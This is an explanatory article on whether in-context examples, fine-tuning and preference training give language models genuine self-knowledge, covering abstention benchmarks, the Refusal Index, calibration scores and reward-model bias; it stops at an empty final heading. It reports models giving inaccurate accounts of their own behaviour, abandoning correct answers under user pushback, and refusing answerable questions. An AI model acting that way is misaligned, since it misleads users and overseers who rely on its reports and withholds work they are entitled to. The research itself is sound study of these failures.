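# Do in-context learning, human feedback and fine-tuning give language models self-knowledge?

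## What self-knowledge means for a language model and how it is scored

In research on language models, self-knowledge means accurate information that a model can report about its own abilities, gaps, behaviour or internal states. A language model is a program that writes by repeatedly computing how likely each possible continuation of a text is and choosing one. It responds just as readily when it lacks the answer to a question as when it has it, and an invented answer reads much like a real one. A model that could distinguish the two would be safer to rely on, because it could flag or withhold doubtful answers.

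*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Yin, Sun and colleagues, 2023) tested 20 models on SelfAware, a set of answerable and unanswerable questions, and reported that worked examples in the prompt and further training on instructions both improved self-knowledge. Other researchers have since credited training on human preferences and several kinds of fine-tuning with similar gains. Researchers dispute what improved, because a model can decline more questions or state lower probabilities for its answers without being any better at predicting which questions it will get wrong.

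### A model that learned to decline

In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) assembled 1,000 questions about the video game Minecraft. The answers to 700 of them are in the game's wiki as of 31 March 2025. The other 300, such as how many armour points copper horse armour gives, are about additions that the wiki documented only later. Each model received five passages from the old wiki with every question and could also use what it had learned in training. Neither source should contain the answers to the 300 later questions, so the right response is to say that the answer is missing.

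One of the models, Trust-Align 3B, is a version of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct trained to answer only from the documents supplied and to decline otherwise. ("3B" means 3 billion weights, the numbers that training adjusts; the leading models have far more.) It correctly declined 89.3% of the late questions, compared with 35.7% for the original model.

The model attempted only 43.6% of the questions that did have answers, while the original had attempted almost all of them. If it had mainly been declining questions it would get wrong, its accuracy on the rest should have risen steeply, but it rose only from 50.3% to 52.2%. Its refusals are therefore weak evidence that it had learned where its knowledge ends. Thakur and colleagues conclude that such training "moves models along the trade-off rather than beyond it".

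The original model scored 43.2% on the 395 answerable questions that Trust-Align 3B declined, which implies that it scored about 57% on the 305 that Trust-Align attempted. Trust-Align therefore tended to decline harder questions, though only modestly. Its accuracy hid this tendency because it did slightly worse than the original model on the questions it attempted. Trust-Align was also trained to decline whenever the documents lack the answer, whereas DeclineCraft gives credit for remembered answers too. Even so, the rise from 35.7% to 89.3% is compatible with much better self-knowledge, slightly better self-knowledge or none. We can tell which only by looking at the pattern of refusals across questions.

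### What a model could know about itself

The Minecraft questions concern whether a model can answer a given question. A model's knowledge boundary separates the questions it answers correctly from those it does not, and it differs for every model. A model can report on its boundary by declining to answer or by stating the probability that it can answer correctly. Instead of relying on what the model says, researchers can also train a probe, a small classifier that reads a property from the model's hidden states (the internal numbers it computes while processing text, also called activations).

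Predicting one's own behaviour is a different task. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user pushes back, separately for each academic subject. They then asked the model to predict those rates. Llama-3.3-70B predicted 0% for every subject, so its predictions don't help identify the subjects where it gives in. *AgentHabit* (2026) compares models' self-descriptions with their recorded work on everyday tasks. In 96.4% of self-reports across 14 models, the model said it typically handles a mistake by explicitly admitting it. Models did this in 22.9% of the observed cases, and it was the most common behaviour in only one of the 14 models.

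A model might also report on its own activations. In one kind of experiment, researchers add a pattern that represents a concept to a model's hidden states and ask the model whether anyone has tampered with them. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that a correct report counts as introspection in the strong sense only if it relies on second-order computation, meaning representations of the model's other representations.

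For each of these targets, we can also ask whether the model has privileged access, meaning information about itself that an outside observer with the same inputs and records lacks. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) illustrates this with an example from the philosophy of mind, in which a person knows whether she is hungry without having to watch what she does. The paper also describes a model that seemed to have similar access because, after writing a sentence, it could name its own sampling temperature, the setting that governs how randomly it picks words. Later work found that the model's report followed the style of the text rather than the setting, and that a different model could infer the temperature just as well from the same prompt and text.

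A model can have self-knowledge without privileged access, just as a patient can learn about herself from a blood test that anyone else could read. Singh and colleagues treat privileged access as necessary for introspection, so saying that a model introspects is a stronger claim than saying it has self-knowledge. Privileged access also matters in practice, because without it an outside predictor could be just as accurate and the model's self-reports would add nothing.

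The usual test is the cross-model control, which checks whether another model predicts the target as well as the target predicts itself. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) applied it to Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, training each on data about itself and on the same kind of data about the other. Each model was predicted equally well by itself and by the other. But such a tie can mislead. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on three models of 7 to 9 billion weights and found that a model's own hidden states were generally no better than a peer's at predicting which questions it would get right. On factual questions, however, the models were both right or both wrong about 80% of the time, so a probe that detected the peer's success could usually predict the target's too. On questions where the two models differed, the target's own states had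 an advantage of about 5% for facts but none for mathematics.

### Prompts, examples and rewards

In-context learning doesn't change a model's weights. The user puts instructions or solved examples in the prompt, and they affect the answers only while they remain there. The effect can be large. Thakur and colleagues also tested Abstain-R1 3B, a model trained to say "I don't know", which comes with its own prompt template. Giving that template to the original model, without the added training, raised correct refusals from 35.7% to 75.7%. The template and training together raised them to 87.7%, so about three quarters of the apparent effect of training came from the prompt.

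Fine-tuning changes a model's weights. Supervised fine-tuning uses prompts paired with target replies, and each update makes those replies more probable. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) describes R-tuning, a common way to teach refusal, which finds the questions a model gets wrong, sets "I don't know" as the target reply for them, and then trains the model. The training set therefore contains information about that particular model's gaps, but the model may instead learn a cruder pattern that happens to fit the same examples.

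Reinforcement learning supplies no target reply. The model writes several replies, a rule or another model scores them, and the update makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Much then depends on the scoring rule. If a right answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, a guess can never do worse than a refusal. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, used a rule with a threshold τ instead:

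- a correct answer earns 1 − τ
- a wrong answer earns −τ
- a refusal earns 0

A right answer scores 1 − τ and a wrong one loses τ, so a model with probability p of being right has an expected score of p(1 − τ) − (1 − p)τ = p − τ if it answers. It should answer when p exceeds τ and abstain otherwise. At τ = 0.85, a right answer scores 0.15 and a wrong one loses 0.85. This rule rewards a model for acting on a good estimate of p but doesn't provide that estimate.

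Human feedback training usually applies the same method with a learned score. People compare pairs of replies, a second model learns to predict which reply they would prefer, and its prediction serves as the reward. Some methods skip the second model and adjust the weights directly using the preferred and rejected replies. Either way, training rewards what people prefer, so it favors a candid statement of doubt only when people prefer that reply.

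### Scoring refusals and probabilities

F1 is the common score for refusals. Yin and colleagues used it, treating unanswerable questions as the class to detect. Precision is then the share of declined questions that were unanswerable, and recall is the share of unanswerable questions that the model declined. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A model can raise its F1 score by declining more questions, even if it cannot tell which ones are unanswerable, and this matters for everything that follows. Suppose 30 of 100 questions are unanswerable and a model declines at random. Its precision will be about 0.3 however often it declines, but its recall grows as it declines more. Declining 10 questions gives an F1 of 0.15, declining 50 gives 0.38, and declining all 100 gives 0.46. Using equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, as in *Stick to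 What You Know* (2026), does not remove the problem, because a model that declines everything then scores 0.67.

Stated probabilities allow finer measurement. A model is calibrated if the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time, and likewise at every other confidence level. To compute calibration error, researchers group answers by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the share correct in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. Guessing scores 0.5 on AUROC.

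Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, and consider three ways in which it might state its confidence.

| | Confidence stated | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.6 on all 100 questions | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| Model B | 0.9 on 50 questions (45 right), 0.3 on the other 50 (15 right) | 0 | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| Model C | 1.0 and 0.8 on the same two groups as B | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.81 |

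A and B are both perfectly calibrated. A's confidence matches its overall success rate, but it is 0.6 for every question, whether A is certain to answer correctly or has no chance of answering correctly. B's confidence also carries information about individual questions. To calculate B's AUROC, we pair each right answer with each wrong one, which gives 60 × 40 = 2,400 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 45 × 35 = 1,575 of them, and the two tie in 750. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (1,575 + 375) / 2,400, or 0.81.

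Model C separates the questions exactly as well as B, but it is so overconfident that its Brier score is worse than A's. Ranking the three by Brier score would therefore put A above C, even though A cannot tell its questions apart. A rule that converts 1.0 to 0.9 and 0.8 to 0.3 would fix C, but no such rule would fix A. The ability to separate right answers from wrong ones is called discrimination. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls it metacognitive sensitivity, a term from psychology.

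The same thing happens with real models. Terven and colleagues had Qwen3-14B judge whether its own answers to trivia questions were true, then rescaled its scores with a two-parameter formula fitted on 500 other questions. The Brier score fell from 0.314 to 0.189, a large improvement by the usual standards. AUROC, which measures discrimination, stayed at 0.779 because the rescaling left the order of the answers unchanged. It rose to 0.852 when they instead trained a separate copy of the model on 8,000 of the original's answers, marked right or wrong.

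AUROC depends on the questions as well as on the model. Confidence separates right answers from wrong ones more easily on a test that mixes easy arithmetic with obscure history than on a uniform one. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) describes measures from signal detection theory meant to separate sensitivity from skill at the task and from a general tendency to be confident, though these often need constrained question formats. Scores that combine accuracy with selectivity have a related fault, because higher accuracy can hide worse selectivity. In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026), training for accuracy alone improved the overall trade-off between answering and erring in 28 of 36 configurations. AUROC got worse in many of those 28, but the gain in accuracy outweighed the loss.

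### What else could explain a gain

The simplest explanation for a rise in refusals is that the model's refusal threshold has moved: it still ranks questions from safe to doubtful in the same order, but starts declining earlier in that ranking. To test for this, Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, make the model answer the questions it declined and check whether its answers are wrong. From the two passes they estimate a Refusal Index, the rank correlation between a model's probability of refusing a question and its probability of getting it wrong. They gave five models four system prompts that urged different degrees of caution. Across prompts, the refusal rate varied by 39% of its average, an F-score based on the share of right answers by 22%, and the index by only 9%. Telling a model to be careful therefore mostly changed how often it declined,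 although Gemma-3-12B was an exception, with an index that varied by 23%.

Training can also teach a model to say "I don't know" in response to prompts of a certain form, even though the reply has little to do with what it knows. One way to check for this is to change the wording or remove the instruction and see whether the model still refuses. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) did this with a model that had seen an explicit instruction to say "I don't know" in only half of its training prompts. When the instruction was removed from every test prompt, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions dropped to zero. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) found another sign of the problem in models that answer questions about images. After training, some of their replies contained both a refusal and an answer.

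Cues in the question are harder to exclude. Some topics and formats are difficult for nearly every model, and a model can guess the answer to a yes-or-no question. The control is a predictor that sees only the question. In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) used a text encoder with 22.7 million weights, which has no access to the target model and holds very little knowledge of its own. It predicted whether LLaMA-3-8B would answer correctly with an AUROC between 0.67 and 0.83, depending on the dataset. On ParaRel, the dataset where the encoder did best, a probe on LLaMA's own hidden states reached 0.89. That is far above the chance level of 0.5 but only 0.06 above the encoder, which is the fair comparison. Seo and colleagues raise the same objection to SelfAware, where "Do you like to go to the mountains?" counts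 as unanswerable whoever is asked. A model can identify such questions from their wording, without any information about itself.

When a model predicts its own behaviour, it may likewise be drawing on general knowledge of AI systems. Training data contains many descriptions of how chatbots act, and an accurate description of a typical assistant fits most assistants fairly well. Blandfort and Pawar therefore use a generic-subject control, in which they ask the model the same question about "capable AI agents in general" and check whether that answer predicts the model's behaviour less well than its answer about itself.

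Finally, a model trained on a record of its own successes and failures may memorise facts about the training domain, for instance that it tends to fail at pharmacology. This is accurate but coarse information about itself, and it doesn't help with subjects missing from the record. Researchers can control for this by keeping whole topics out of training and testing on those. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) did this with ten open-weight models, none very large, in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*. On questions close to the training data, the trained confidence followed the models' actual accuracy. On more distant questions, it followed output consistency, meaning how concentrated a model's answers to one question are, whether or not they are right.

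## Instructions and examples in the prompt

The claim that examples in a prompt give a model self-knowledge goes back to SelfAware, a 2023 dataset of answerable and unanswerable questions. Yin and colleagues gathered 2,858 possibly unanswerable questions from websites such as Quora and HowStuffWorks. Three analysts, who could use search engines, judged each question independently. The researchers kept the 1,032 that all three considered unanswerable. They then added 2,337 answerable questions from three existing datasets, choosing those closest in meaning to the unanswerable ones so that the two groups would be harder to tell apart by topic.

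In a sample of 100 unanswerable questions, 27 were about personal preference, 25 about unsettled science, 23 about philosophy and 15 about an imagined future. The other 10 were arithmetic problems with too many unknown quantities.

### The SelfAware experiment

Yin and colleagues asked 20 models the questions using three kinds of prompt. The direct prompt contained only the question. The instruction prompt added advice to think carefully and to reply "The answer is unknown" if the question was unanswerable or unknowable. The example prompt placed six solved questions before the new one, three with ordinary answers and three ending in "Thus, the answer is unknown."

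A program then scored the replies. It split each reply into short overlapping pieces and compared the meaning of each piece with 16 reference sentences, such as "It is impossible to know" and "I'm not sure". A reply counted as declining if any piece had a similarity above 0.75 to any reference sentence. Yin and colleagues chose this cutoff after checking 100 replies from OpenAI's text-davinci-002 by hand. At 0.75, the program made no false detections and found 85% of the replies that expressed uncertainty.

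F1, the measure of self-knowledge, rose with model size and with examples in the prompt. For davinci, the largest of the original GPT-3 models, the prompt with examples improved F1 by 27.96% over the direct prompt. Models tuned to follow instructions also beat base models, which have learned only to continue text. Vicuna-13B, a tuned relative of Meta's LLaMA, outscored the untuned LLaMA-65B, which has five times as many weights. Without examples, GPT-4 scored highest of the models, at 75.47%, while two human volunteers averaged 84.93%.

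The comparison with people is flawed. Each volunteer judged 100 questions drawn at random, and their published recall scores were 78.26% and 76.81%. These are 54/69 and 53/69, and no other denominator up to 100 gives 76.81%. So 69 of the 100 questions belonged to the class the volunteers had to detect. But a random hundred from SelfAware should contain about 31 unanswerable questions and 69 answerable ones. Most likely, the human scores measure detection of answerable questions, while the model scores measure detection of unanswerable ones.

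If so, we can use the published figures to rescore the volunteers the way the models were meant to be scored. This gives F1 scores of about 72% and 76%, an average slightly below GPT-4's. If the sample really did contain 69 unanswerable questions, calling every question unanswerable would have scored 82%, only three points below the volunteers. Neither reading supports a large human lead, and GPT-4's score also comes from just 100 questions.

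### What six examples can teach

A model that labels every SelfAware question unanswerable identifies all 1,032 that are. Its precision is 1,032/3,369, or 30.6%, and its F1 is 2 × 0.306 × 1 / (0.306 + 1), or 46.9%. A model that labels a random 14% of the questions unanswerable has an F1 of about 19%. It could therefore gain 28 points by labeling every question unanswerable, without learning to distinguish between them. Even if davinci's 27.96% gain is in percentage points, its size doesn't show that examples helped the model tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

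The examples also supply the wording that the scoring program detects. "The answer is unknown", the first of the 16 reference sentences, appears in the instruction prompt and, after the word "Thus", at the end of every example where the question is declined. Asked whether you would rather be shot into space or explore the deepest sea, a model with only the direct prompt might reply that it depends on what you enjoy. That reply is sensible but may not be similar enough to any reference sentence for the program to detect it. With the examples, the same model can express the same judgement in words that the program detects.

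It is hard to say how much of the gain this explains. If the program misses 15% of uncertain replies, as it did for text-davinci-002, even a model that sorted perfectly would lose only about eight points. But Yin and colleagues took the reference sentences from replies by GPT-3 and its tuned versions, and they acknowledge that other models may express uncertainty differently. The program could therefore miss more of the uncertain replies from LLaMA and related models.

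The examples also show the model what kinds of question the dataset counts as unanswerable. The three declined questions are about the nearest extraterrestrial civilisation, nuclear war in 2050, and how many buses a school trip needs when the number of teachers is missing. SelfAware has similar questions about whether we are alone in the universe, what the fastest transport will be in 2050, and how long a boy's money will last if he spends "3 or 5 dollar a week". A model can learn from the examples to recognise such questions, which is useful but is knowledge about questions rather than about itself. Every model received the same six examples, so they can't have contained information about the gaps in any particular model's knowledge.

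Defenders of the original claim can reply that the examples may have brought out information davinci already had. A base model continues text, and most written questions come with an answer, so davinci might represent a question as unanswerable and still write an answer to it. The results are compatible with this, since davinci came close to its tuned versions when the prompt included examples. Self-knowledge means information that a model can report, so getting it to report more would count as a gain, provided that its refusals also became more selective.

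GPT-4's F1 of 75.47% shows that it could tell many of the unanswerable questions from the answerable ones. Declining questions at random would give an average F1 of at most 46.9%. Even if GPT-4 declined every unanswerable question, that score would require at least 61% of the questions it declined to be unanswerable, twice the share of such questions in the dataset.

### Questions nobody can answer

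But this differs from recognising its own gaps. GPT-4 answered only 42.64% of the answerable questions correctly, text-davinci-001, an early tuned model, 10.61%, and the smallest tuned model 2.48%. All three figures may be too low, because a reply counted as right only if it contained the reference answer. Yin and colleagues reasoned that the models should know the answers because they were trained on Wikipedia, which contains them. Their scoring therefore counts every refusal of an answerable question as a mistake, even when the model would have answered wrongly.

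SelfAware's F1 penalises self-knowledge in models that get many answerable questions wrong. If GPT-4 could perfectly predict which questions it would answer correctly, it would decline all 1,032 unanswerable questions and also the 57% of answerable ones that it gets wrong, about 1,340 more. Its precision would be 43.5% and its F1 about 61%, well below the real GPT-4's score. A text-davinci-001 with the same ability would get an F1 of about 50%, only three points more than a model that declines everything.

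The finding that larger models do better has not held in later tests either. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) uses 20 datasets to assemble more than 35,000 questions that a model should decline. Some have unknown answers, and others have false premises, missing details or answers that may have changed since training. Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights declined almost the same share of the questions. *Abstain-R1* (2026), the paper behind the 3B model in the Minecraft test, still uses SelfAware and reports no steady improvement from larger models or stronger reasoning models.

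Kirichenko and colleagues also wrote a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the user's question, that made models decline to answer more often. They did not think it fixed the models' inability to reason about uncertainty. They chose recall as their main score because the models rarely declined without cause, but a prompt that merely encourages refusals will also raise recall. To find out whether a prompt helps models tell which questions to decline, we need a score that doesn't change when only the refusal threshold changes.

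### How the Refusal Index works

Pan and colleagues designed the Refusal Index for this purpose. It compares the model's refusals with its own errors instead of with a list of unanswerable questions. In principle, we would rank the questions by how likely the model is to refuse them and again by how likely it is to get them wrong, then correlate the two rankings. The index is 1 if the model is always more likely to refuse the questions it is more likely to get wrong, and 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

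A single run shows whether the model refused a question but not how likely it was to refuse. Pan and colleagues therefore estimate the correlation from their two passes. In the first, the model may refuse questions, and in the second, it must answer the ones it refused.

Together the passes place every question in one of four groups: refused and wrong, refused and right, attempted and wrong, or attempted and right. To get from these four counts to a correlation, Pan and colleagues assume that each question has two hidden scores. One, *Z_R*, expresses how strongly the model leans towards refusing, and the other, *Z_W*, how strongly it leans towards error. Both follow the standard bell curve, with correlation ρ between them. The model refuses when *Z_R* passes a threshold and errs when *Z_W* passes another. If *r* is the share of questions refused and μ the share wrong under forced answering,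 the thresholds are

τ_R = Φ⁻¹(1 − r) and τ_W = Φ⁻¹(1 − μ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution of the bell curve. A Gaussian copula links the two scores. It is a formula for the probability that a question falls within the lowest share *u* of one ranking and the lowest share *v* of the other:

C(u, v) = Φ_ρ(Φ⁻¹(u), Φ⁻¹(v)),

where Φ_ρ is the joint distribution of two bell-curve scores with correlation ρ. The formula works on ranks alone, so it requires no assumption about how the refusal or error probabilities themselves are spread. For any ρ, it gives the share of questions that should be both refused and wrong, and the other three shares follow by subtraction. Pan and colleagues take the ρ that makes the four observed counts most probable and convert it to a rank correlation:

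Refusal Index = (6/π) arcsin(ρ/2).

Suppose a model refuses 50 of 100 questions and would get 50 of the 100 wrong. If refusals were unrelated to errors, it would get about 25 of the refused questions wrong. If the actual number is 35, ρ is 0.59 and the index is 0.57. If the model became less cautious and refused only 20 questions, but ρ stayed the same, it would get about 17 of those 20 wrong. The share of refusals that are justified would rise from 70% to about 83% and accuracy on attempted questions would fall from 70% to about 59%, while the index would remain 0.57.

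One table of four counts can't test the bell-curve assumption, because some value of ρ will usually fit the counts. For a better check, Pan and colleagues measured refusal probabilities directly, sampling each question 100 times and calculating an AUROC from how often the model refused. Across models, the index had an 85% correlation with that AUROC, higher than any other score they tried.

### Four degrees of caution

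They then used the index to test the effect of the prompt. The questions came from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions that are hard even for leading models. Each of the four prompts combined an instruction with ten examples. The mildest prompt had an instruction to answer only when confident, and none of its examples showed a refusal. The strictest had an instruction to prefer refusing to risking a mistake, and six of its examples showed refusals. The two prompts in between had one and four refusals.

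The labels in these examples don't depend on what the model knows. One example asks when Baleka Mbete became deputy president of South Africa. The reply is 2008 in the prompt that forces an answer and a refusal in the strictest prompt, whether or not the model being tested could answer the question. The examples could therefore teach a model how often to refuse, but not which questions it is unable to answer.

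The results fit that description. From the mildest prompt to the strictest, the refusal rate of the five models rose on average by 98% of its mean. The share of attempted questions answered correctly rose by 49% of its mean, which would look like success if it were the only score. The index rose by only 7% of its mean, going up in three models and down in two.

Gemma-3-12B was the exception, with a rise of 42%. It is a weak counterexample because it got only about 5% of the questions right, which left few right answers for it to separate from the wrong ones. The published estimate of its index, 0.25, is also unreliable because it falls outside its own 95% interval of −0.07 to 0.19.

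Pan and colleagues changed the instruction and the examples together, so we can't tell which of them affected the refusal rates. The index also doesn't test privileged access, since a model can sort questions by cues that anybody could see. The experiment does show that the models had some ability to sort questions before they were prompted to be cautious. Across 16 models, including several commercial ones from 2024 and 2025, the index ranged from 0.12 to 0.52. The models' ability to sort questions changed little when they became more cautious.

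Other changes to a prompt may do harm. Pan and colleagues found an average index of 0.48 on questions that relied on memory alone. The average was 0.32 when they mixed in questions whose accompanying documents lacked the answer, and 0.24 with contradictory documents. The comparison is rough because the questions differed as well as the documents.

A stricter test of examples would keep the number of refusals fixed but shuffle which questions are refused. If the model then sorted new questions just as well, it must have learned only the refusal phrase and its frequency from the examples. *When Demonstrations Fail* (2026) describes a test of this kind with models that process audio. Pairing each clip with another clip's label did not affect how reliably the models produced the required format, and on most tasks they seemed to use examples mainly to learn the format and the possible labels.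 But transcription got worse, because the correct transcript depends closely on the clip.

Refusals may not behave like the audio tasks. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026), models learned faster from correct labels than from inverted ones. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), fine-tuning on shuffled confidence targets produced confidence that didn't discriminate at all between correct and incorrect answers. Some refusal prompts already contain partly arbitrary labels. For one set of medical examples, *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) made "Abstain" the correct reply to a random half of the altered questions.

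### An option called Cerulean

The prompt can also make models decline to answer more often without including any examples. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, three recent commercial models that are smaller or cheaper than their makers' best. The models were given 1,000 logic problems in which a conclusion is either true or false given some premises. With "Unknown" added as a third option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time on average, and accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. On the harder of the two problem sets, GPT-5.4-nano chose it for 69.4% of the problems.

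Ling and colleagues then replaced "Unknown" with a random word, either "Triangular" or "Cerulean". The models chose the random word almost as often as they had chosen "Unknown". One wrote that it would use "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty". The researchers conclude that models have learned to imitate the surface pattern of abstaining.

The random word is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because in formal logic a set of premises may neither prove nor refute a conclusion, so a third option is easy to interpret whatever its name. Adding "Unknown" to ordinary four-option exams had little effect, with the models choosing it for at most 7.4% of questions. The models also distinguished problems with no determinate answer from true-or-false ones by a wide margin.

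For their other main evidence, Ling and colleagues gave the models the abandoned problems again without the "Unknown" option. Accuracy was around 66%, and they infer that the models could have answered. But with two options, a model that knew a third of the answers and guessed the rest would also get about 66%. The models had averaged about 79% on all the problems, which implies roughly 86% on those they did not abandon. They were therefore abandoning harder problems, as Trust-Align did in the Minecraft test, but also many that they could solve.

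When the models were asked whether they had abstained because of their own limitations or because the problem was unanswerable, they gave the second reason in 94.6% to 100% of cases, even though all of these problems had answers.

In the same experiment, Ling and colleagues tested four sizes of Gemma 4, each in a base version and a version tuned to follow instructions. Tuning made the smaller models more accurate and more likely to choose "Unknown", while the larger models chose it at similar rates with or without tuning. Some of the advantage that Yin and colleagues found for tuned models over base models on SelfAware could therefore come from declining more often, which raises F1 there even when the extra refusals are random.

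### Examples of stated confidence

*A Calibrated Reflection Approach for Enhancing Confidence Estimation in LLMs* (2026) makes a similar claim about numerical confidence, that a few examples of correct and incorrect predictions help a model "better gauge its own performance". Yang, Wu and colleagues tested the idea in *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) on three open-weight models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. They asked each model how likely it was to answer a question correctly, with and without three examples in the prompt. They calculated the Brier score by comparing these estimates with the model's success rate over 100 attempts, instead of with a single right or wrong answer.

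The table below adds a baseline, the score for giving the model's average success rate as the probability for every question. We calculate it by subtracting 1/3 − *m* + *m*² from the score for stating random probabilities, where *m* is the model's average success rate. Yang and colleagues report both *m* and the score for random probabilities.

| | Trivia, no examples | Trivia, three examples | Trivia, constant | Maths, no examples | Maths, three examples | Maths, constant |
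|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 0.272 | 0.280 | 0.191 | 0.044 | 0.042 | 0.041 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.246 | 0.272 | 0.192 | 0.046 | 0.043 | 0.041 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.120 | 0.122 | 0.158 | 0.025 | 0.024 | 0.027 |

On trivia, examples made the score worse for all three models. With examples, Olmo scored slightly worse than random probabilities, which would have scored 0.275. On school mathematics, examples improved all three scores a little, but Olmo and Qwen still didn't beat a constant probability. These models solve about 93% of the mathematics problems, so giving every problem the same high probability works well. Only gpt-oss-20b beat the constant on either test, and it did so with or without examples.

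None of these examples described the model's own record, so perhaps we shouldn't expect them to reveal its weaknesses. *REHEARSE* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) included that record in the prompt. Each of four models first played 50 rounds of a game, answering multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions and stating its confidence. A right answer at 90% confidence earned 55 points and a wrong one lost 87. The prompt for other tests then included the full history and a running verdict on whether the model was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated.

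On average, adding the history to a prompt that already asked for step-by-step reasoning cut calibration error from 0.166 to 0.130, while AUROC fell slightly, from 0.692 to 0.677. The models' stated probabilities matched their accuracy more closely, but the models were no better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. Without step-by-step reasoning, the history raised AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-27B and lowered it for o3-mini and gpt-oss-20b. Ten rounds worked about as well as fifty, as we would expect if the models learned only something general from the history, such as their tendency to be overconfident.

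Another result suggests the models didn't learn much from the points. Fang and colleagues tried an alternative rule under which a right answer at confidence *c* earns c − 1/4 and a wrong one loses the same amount. This rule doesn't reward honest probabilities, although they say it does. A model with probability *q* of being right has an expected score of (2q − 1)(c − 1/4), so it does best by stating the highest confidence allowed whenever *q* is above one half. If the models had been following the points, this rule should have made them more overconfident. But in tests on two models, calibration error differed by only 0.011 on average between the rules, and AUROC was nearly the same. The plain-language verdict may have mattered more than the scores. Giving a model another model's history, with the verdict unchanged, would show whether the details of its own record matter.

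## Training on human preferences

Developers usually train a model on human feedback after supervised fine-tuning, as a late step in turning a base model into an assistant. Most before-and-after measurements suggest that this training makes the model's probabilities less trustworthy. But developers can use the same methods to reward a model for admitting ignorance.

### How confidence enters the reward

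The reward model, which learns to predict which of two replies people prefer, gives each reply a score *R*. Training fits the scores so that

P(A preferred to B) = σ(R_A − R_B), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

If reply A scores 1 point higher than reply B, there is a 73% chance that people prefer A, and a 2-point gap raises this to 88%. The reward model can use anything that distinguishes preferred replies from rejected ones, including their tone. An algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then adjusts the language model's weights so that its replies earn higher scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one, using a frozen copy of the starting model as the reference.

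*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether reward models favour confident replies by adding a line such as "Confidence: 8" to each reply in pairs of better and worse replies. When two copies of the same reply differed only in this number, the reward models consistently favoured the copy with a confidence of 7 to 10 over the one with 0 to 3. This preference is reasonable for good replies, but it also appeared for the worse ones. The models chose the worse reply much more often than before when it had the high number and the better reply had the low one.

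Data for training reward models rarely contain numerical confidence scores, so these models probably learned a preference from other wording and applied it to the scores. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports average scores from a reward model built by OpenAssistant, an open-source project. Plain answers scored 4.03, answers with an emphatic phrase 0.82, and hedged answers −1.86. People relied on plain and emphatic answers about equally often (86% and 89% of the time) but on hedged answers only 10% of the time. The reward model penalised hedging most, but it also scored emphatic answers below plain ones, so it wasn't simply rewarding certainty.

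### Why rewards make a model more certain

Even if people cared only about correctness, training on rewards could still make a model overconfident. Suppose that, given everything a model has learned, answer A has a 60% chance of being right and answer B has 40%. In pretraining, the model's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that came next. Its average loss is 0.673 if it gives A a probability of 60%, 0.696 if it gives 70% and 1.85 if it gives 99%. The loss is lowest when the model gives A its true probability.

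*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) proposes an explanation for why base models tend to be well calibrated. If a model gave its favourite answer 70% of the time but was right on only 60% of such questions, it could reduce its loss by giving that answer less often. Pretraining should already have made such an easy improvement. The argument applies only if the model can tell, before it starts writing, how its answers are likely to be distributed. The researchers tested this on Qwen2.5 base models answering school mathematics questions, by training a small add-on to predict that distribution from the question alone. Calibration was better where the add-on predicted well.

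Training with a reward can make a model more consistent than its accuracy justifies. If answer A is right 60% of the time and B 40%, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a model that gives A 60% of the time and B 40% gets an average reward of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. A model that always gives A gets 0.60. Training therefore favours always giving A, and repeated samples will then all agree on an answer that is right only 60% of the time. Developers usually limit this effect by adding a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

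*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on the same data in several ways, none of which used human preferences. For DPO, the preferred reply was the correct label, and the rejected one was a random wrong label or, for mathematics and trivia, an empty reply. Supervised fine-tuning gave well-calibrated confidence, while DPO and reinforcement learning made calibration worse. This result suggests that overconfidence can arise without a preference for assured answers, though such a preference can add to it.

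### Calibration before and after

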